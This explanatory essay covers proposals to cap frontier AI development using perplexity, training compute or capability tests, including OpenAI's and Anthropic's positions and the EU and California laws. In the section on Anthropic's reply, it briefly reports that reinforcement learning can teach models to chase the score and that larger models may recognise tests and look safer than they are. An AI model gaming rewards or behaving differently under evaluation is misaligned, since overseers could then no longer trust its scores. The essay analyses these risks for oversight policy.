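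Perplexity also depends on how software splits the text into tokens. Suppose a second developer's software cuts each of the three words in the first example in half, and the developer's model also gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/64. With six tokens instead of three, the perplexity is 64^(1/6), or 2. This is half the first model's perplexity, although the second model predicted the text no better. Mint's *Explained* gives the usual rule that perplexity can compare models only on the same text, split in the same way.

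Measuring in bits per byte solves the splitting problem. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. If the three words take up 15 bytes of storage, both models score 6/15, or 0.4 bits per byte. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

### OpenAI publishes its record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with figures that companies normally keep secret. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The percentages below are the typical (geometric average) probability that a model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

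| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests become uninformative as models improve. Those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4, because models had nearly reached the maximum score, but perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has stayed informative. Pachocki also warns that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as soon as 2027, and that methods of monitoring AI probably won't improve as fast. He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other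 measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, which cites Reuters, the proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

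Choosing the number would be hard because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values, and he doesn't claim to know what will appear below 0.70. A limit there would be based on a guess, from a few earlier cases, that something important happens nearby.

The link between loss and ability may also be looser than the table suggests. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that almost everything about AI has been improving at once, so the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results that came with it. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, so OpenAI's perplexity figures show almost none of the progress made in between. Developers made most of that progress by training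 models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason at length.

### A curve that bends in 2026

Two days after the essay, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. This change affects how soon a developer would reach a limit. At the recent rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

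The ratio is uncertain for several reasons. It comes from 13 models, and the steeper line is based on only the few that OpenAI trained in 2026. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the newer software split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an unimproved model's log-perplexity would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95. In that case, part of the flat stretch before 2026 could be an artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worries that the curve's whole shape might be an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small.

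Figures from two other companies make a pure artefact less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, using the same tokens, and got 0.819. This is close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so another company's model can come close to OpenAI's recent figures. Anthropic's curve, measured on different text, also ends with a large drop for an unreleased model of November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures.

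If the bend is real, its cause is still in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The steep part would then show a company catching up, rather than AI speeding up its own development, which would be alarming. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Catching up seems the best explanation for now, and it implies that the recent rate may not last.

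Even a correct curve is hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. It can't be 0, because a model would have to predict every token with certainty, and programmers make some choices that nobody could foresee. If the lowest possible value for OpenAI's code is 0.3, moving from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 25% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same move removed 48%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest value. Equal steps in log-perplexity are therefore unlikely to be equal steps in ability, and nobody has a theory that would give the right spacing, like the one Thomson had for temperature.

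### Limits relative to human ability

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a proposal for the whole industry, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as building on Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability. For the first threshold, the safeguards would mainly concern whether people can monitor the model.

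The proposal calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. The comparison is awkward because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while the perplexity scale has no human reference point. Nobody can say that a log-perplexity of 0.80 matches a good engineer and 0.70 surpasses any engineer. Developers would have to use other tests to find when a model reaches human level, then check its log-perplexity at that point. The limit would depend mostly on those tests, and their results would also depend on training that perplexity doesn't reflect.

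Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that a company can be careful without falling behind, provided its rivals keep to the same limits. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it couldn't tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This reason for shared limits doesn't depend on the choice of measure, and a number that everyone can calculate in the same way may be more useful here than a better number that companies interpret differently.

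### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing against basing a limit on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

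IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of finished models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

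GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly stronger. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap of this kind, with almost the same loss but ability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

The index is built from tests and shares their faults, and developers may have trained the later models on similar tasks, so some of the 22 points could come from these problems. It would be hard to explain all 22 this way, though, because Pachocki similarly writes that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

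OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone, so the table is a stronger objection to a single limit than to OpenAI's plan. The deeper disagreement is about what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki describes it as drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If each pretrained model has a ceiling on what later training can draw out, a limit on loss would eventually cap ability too, even if a model like o3 got around it for a while. If the ceiling is very high or doesn't exist, the limit would do little. The table shows that there was room for large gains over GPT-4o, but not how large the gains could become.

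Kaplan also warns that, under a limit, companies that couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score. In Anthropic's recent reports on its models, an automated score for misaligned behaviour was lower for models with larger pretraining, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, the limit would push developers away from the safer way of making models stronger. Kaplan cautions that the larger models may also be better at recognising tests, which would make them look safer than they are. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's points, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and might then jump further once the limit rose.

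Kaplan expects Goodhart's law to apply to loss as well. Under a limit, a developer close to the threshold would want its model to look worse at predicting text. If the test text were code, the developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. But companies also like to show investors and customers that they are ahead, which gives them a reason to want a low loss.

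Comparing companies would also be difficult. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company uses its own data and units. Microsoft's test on OpenAI's code shows that a direct comparison is possible, but the code would have to stay out of every company's training data, and each company would have to trust whoever held it.

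Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. These measures come closer to what people are worried about. They also bring back the problems of tests and AI judges, and several need a regulator or an agreement that doesn't exist yet.

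### Limits that already count computation

Lawmakers have already chosen a simpler quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easy to estimate. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at half speed on average, together they perform 10¹⁹ a second. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 12 days and 10²⁶ would take about 116 days.

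The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has this status if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

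California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model trained on a wide range of data) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the law gives the term no other meaning, a developer can dispute the arithmetic but can't argue that a model above the threshold isn't a frontier model, and the state can't argue that a very capable model below it is one.

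Under a presumption, therefore, the count can be right and the conclusion wrong. If a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that predicts the weather from written reports and is useless for anything else, it could accept the count in Europe and still dispute the model's status. If another company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that outperforms everything else on the market, California's definition doesn't cover it. Only a change in the law could correct that, just as only the league can change the strike zone.

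Models like that second one may already exist. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures include everything California counts, the state's definition leaves out some of the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic could still have duties as a company if it has trained any model above the line, but the duties attached to each new frontier model wouldn't apply to these. The presumption at 10²⁵ is more likely to cover them, and the Commission can also reach any that fall below it.

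### The case for a crude measure

Counting operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, and McCandlish's disclosure shows that it is getting worse. It still has advantages. A company knows the approximate count before training starts, when a limit is easiest to enforce. An inspector can check records of chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills without seeing the model. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can't affect the count.

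A limit on loss falls somewhere between a limit on operations and one based on tests of ability. A company can check loss throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. Loss also reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason, since much of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

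| | Operations used in training | Perplexity | Tests of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers better pretraining methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registers reinforcement learning | Yes, by its cost | No | Yes |
| Available before the model is finished | Yes | Yes, during pretraining | No |
| What an inspector needs | Records of chips and power | The pretrained model and a secret text | The finished model and secret tests |

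None of the columns would work as the definition of a dangerous model. The first two are much more defensible as triggers for a closer look, because a trigger can be wrong about some models as long as it is easy to measure, hard to fake and unlikely to miss the models that matter, and someone then takes the closer look. Using both would help, since o3 is an example of what perplexity misses and Anthropic's 2026 models are examples of what a count of operations misses. A highly efficient model whose strength came mostly from reinforcement learning might still escape both, so Kaplan's tests of finished models would also be needed.

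The European approach suits a crude measure better than California's. It treats the number as only a presumption, so regulators can set it low enough to catch most of the models they care about and let developers contest the mistakes. California uses the number as a definition, so every mistake lasts until someone rewrites the law. However, a presumption gives officials discretion, which companies with good lawyers will use, while a definition is quick to apply and the same for everyone. California's law partly makes up for its rigidity by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend changes.

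### The three questions

Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two models, as it does for GPT-4.5 and o3. The broad trend is more reliable, since loss falls over time in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures even though the companies used different text. The factor of seven is much less certain because it depends on one company's models and one body of code, and it could change considerably with another text.

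Few people can show that a perplexity figure is wrong, because doing so requires the pretrained model and OpenAI's private code. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the code but tested its own model. It is easier to investigate whether the figure misrepresents a model's ability, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. In Europe, a developer who thinks its model is misclassified because of the count of operations can take the evidence to the Commission. In California, evidence about a model's abilities does not affect whether it is a frontier model.

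Calculating perplexity on held-out text doesn't change the model, but a limit based on perplexity would very likely change later models, by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning and by giving developers a reason to stop just short of the limit. No such limit exists yet, so nobody can observe these effects. Thresholds based on the number of operations do exist, so researchers could look for models that cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. McCandlish's disclosure isn't evidence that developers are responding to those thresholds, since a company has reason to use less computation anyway if it can get the same result for less money.
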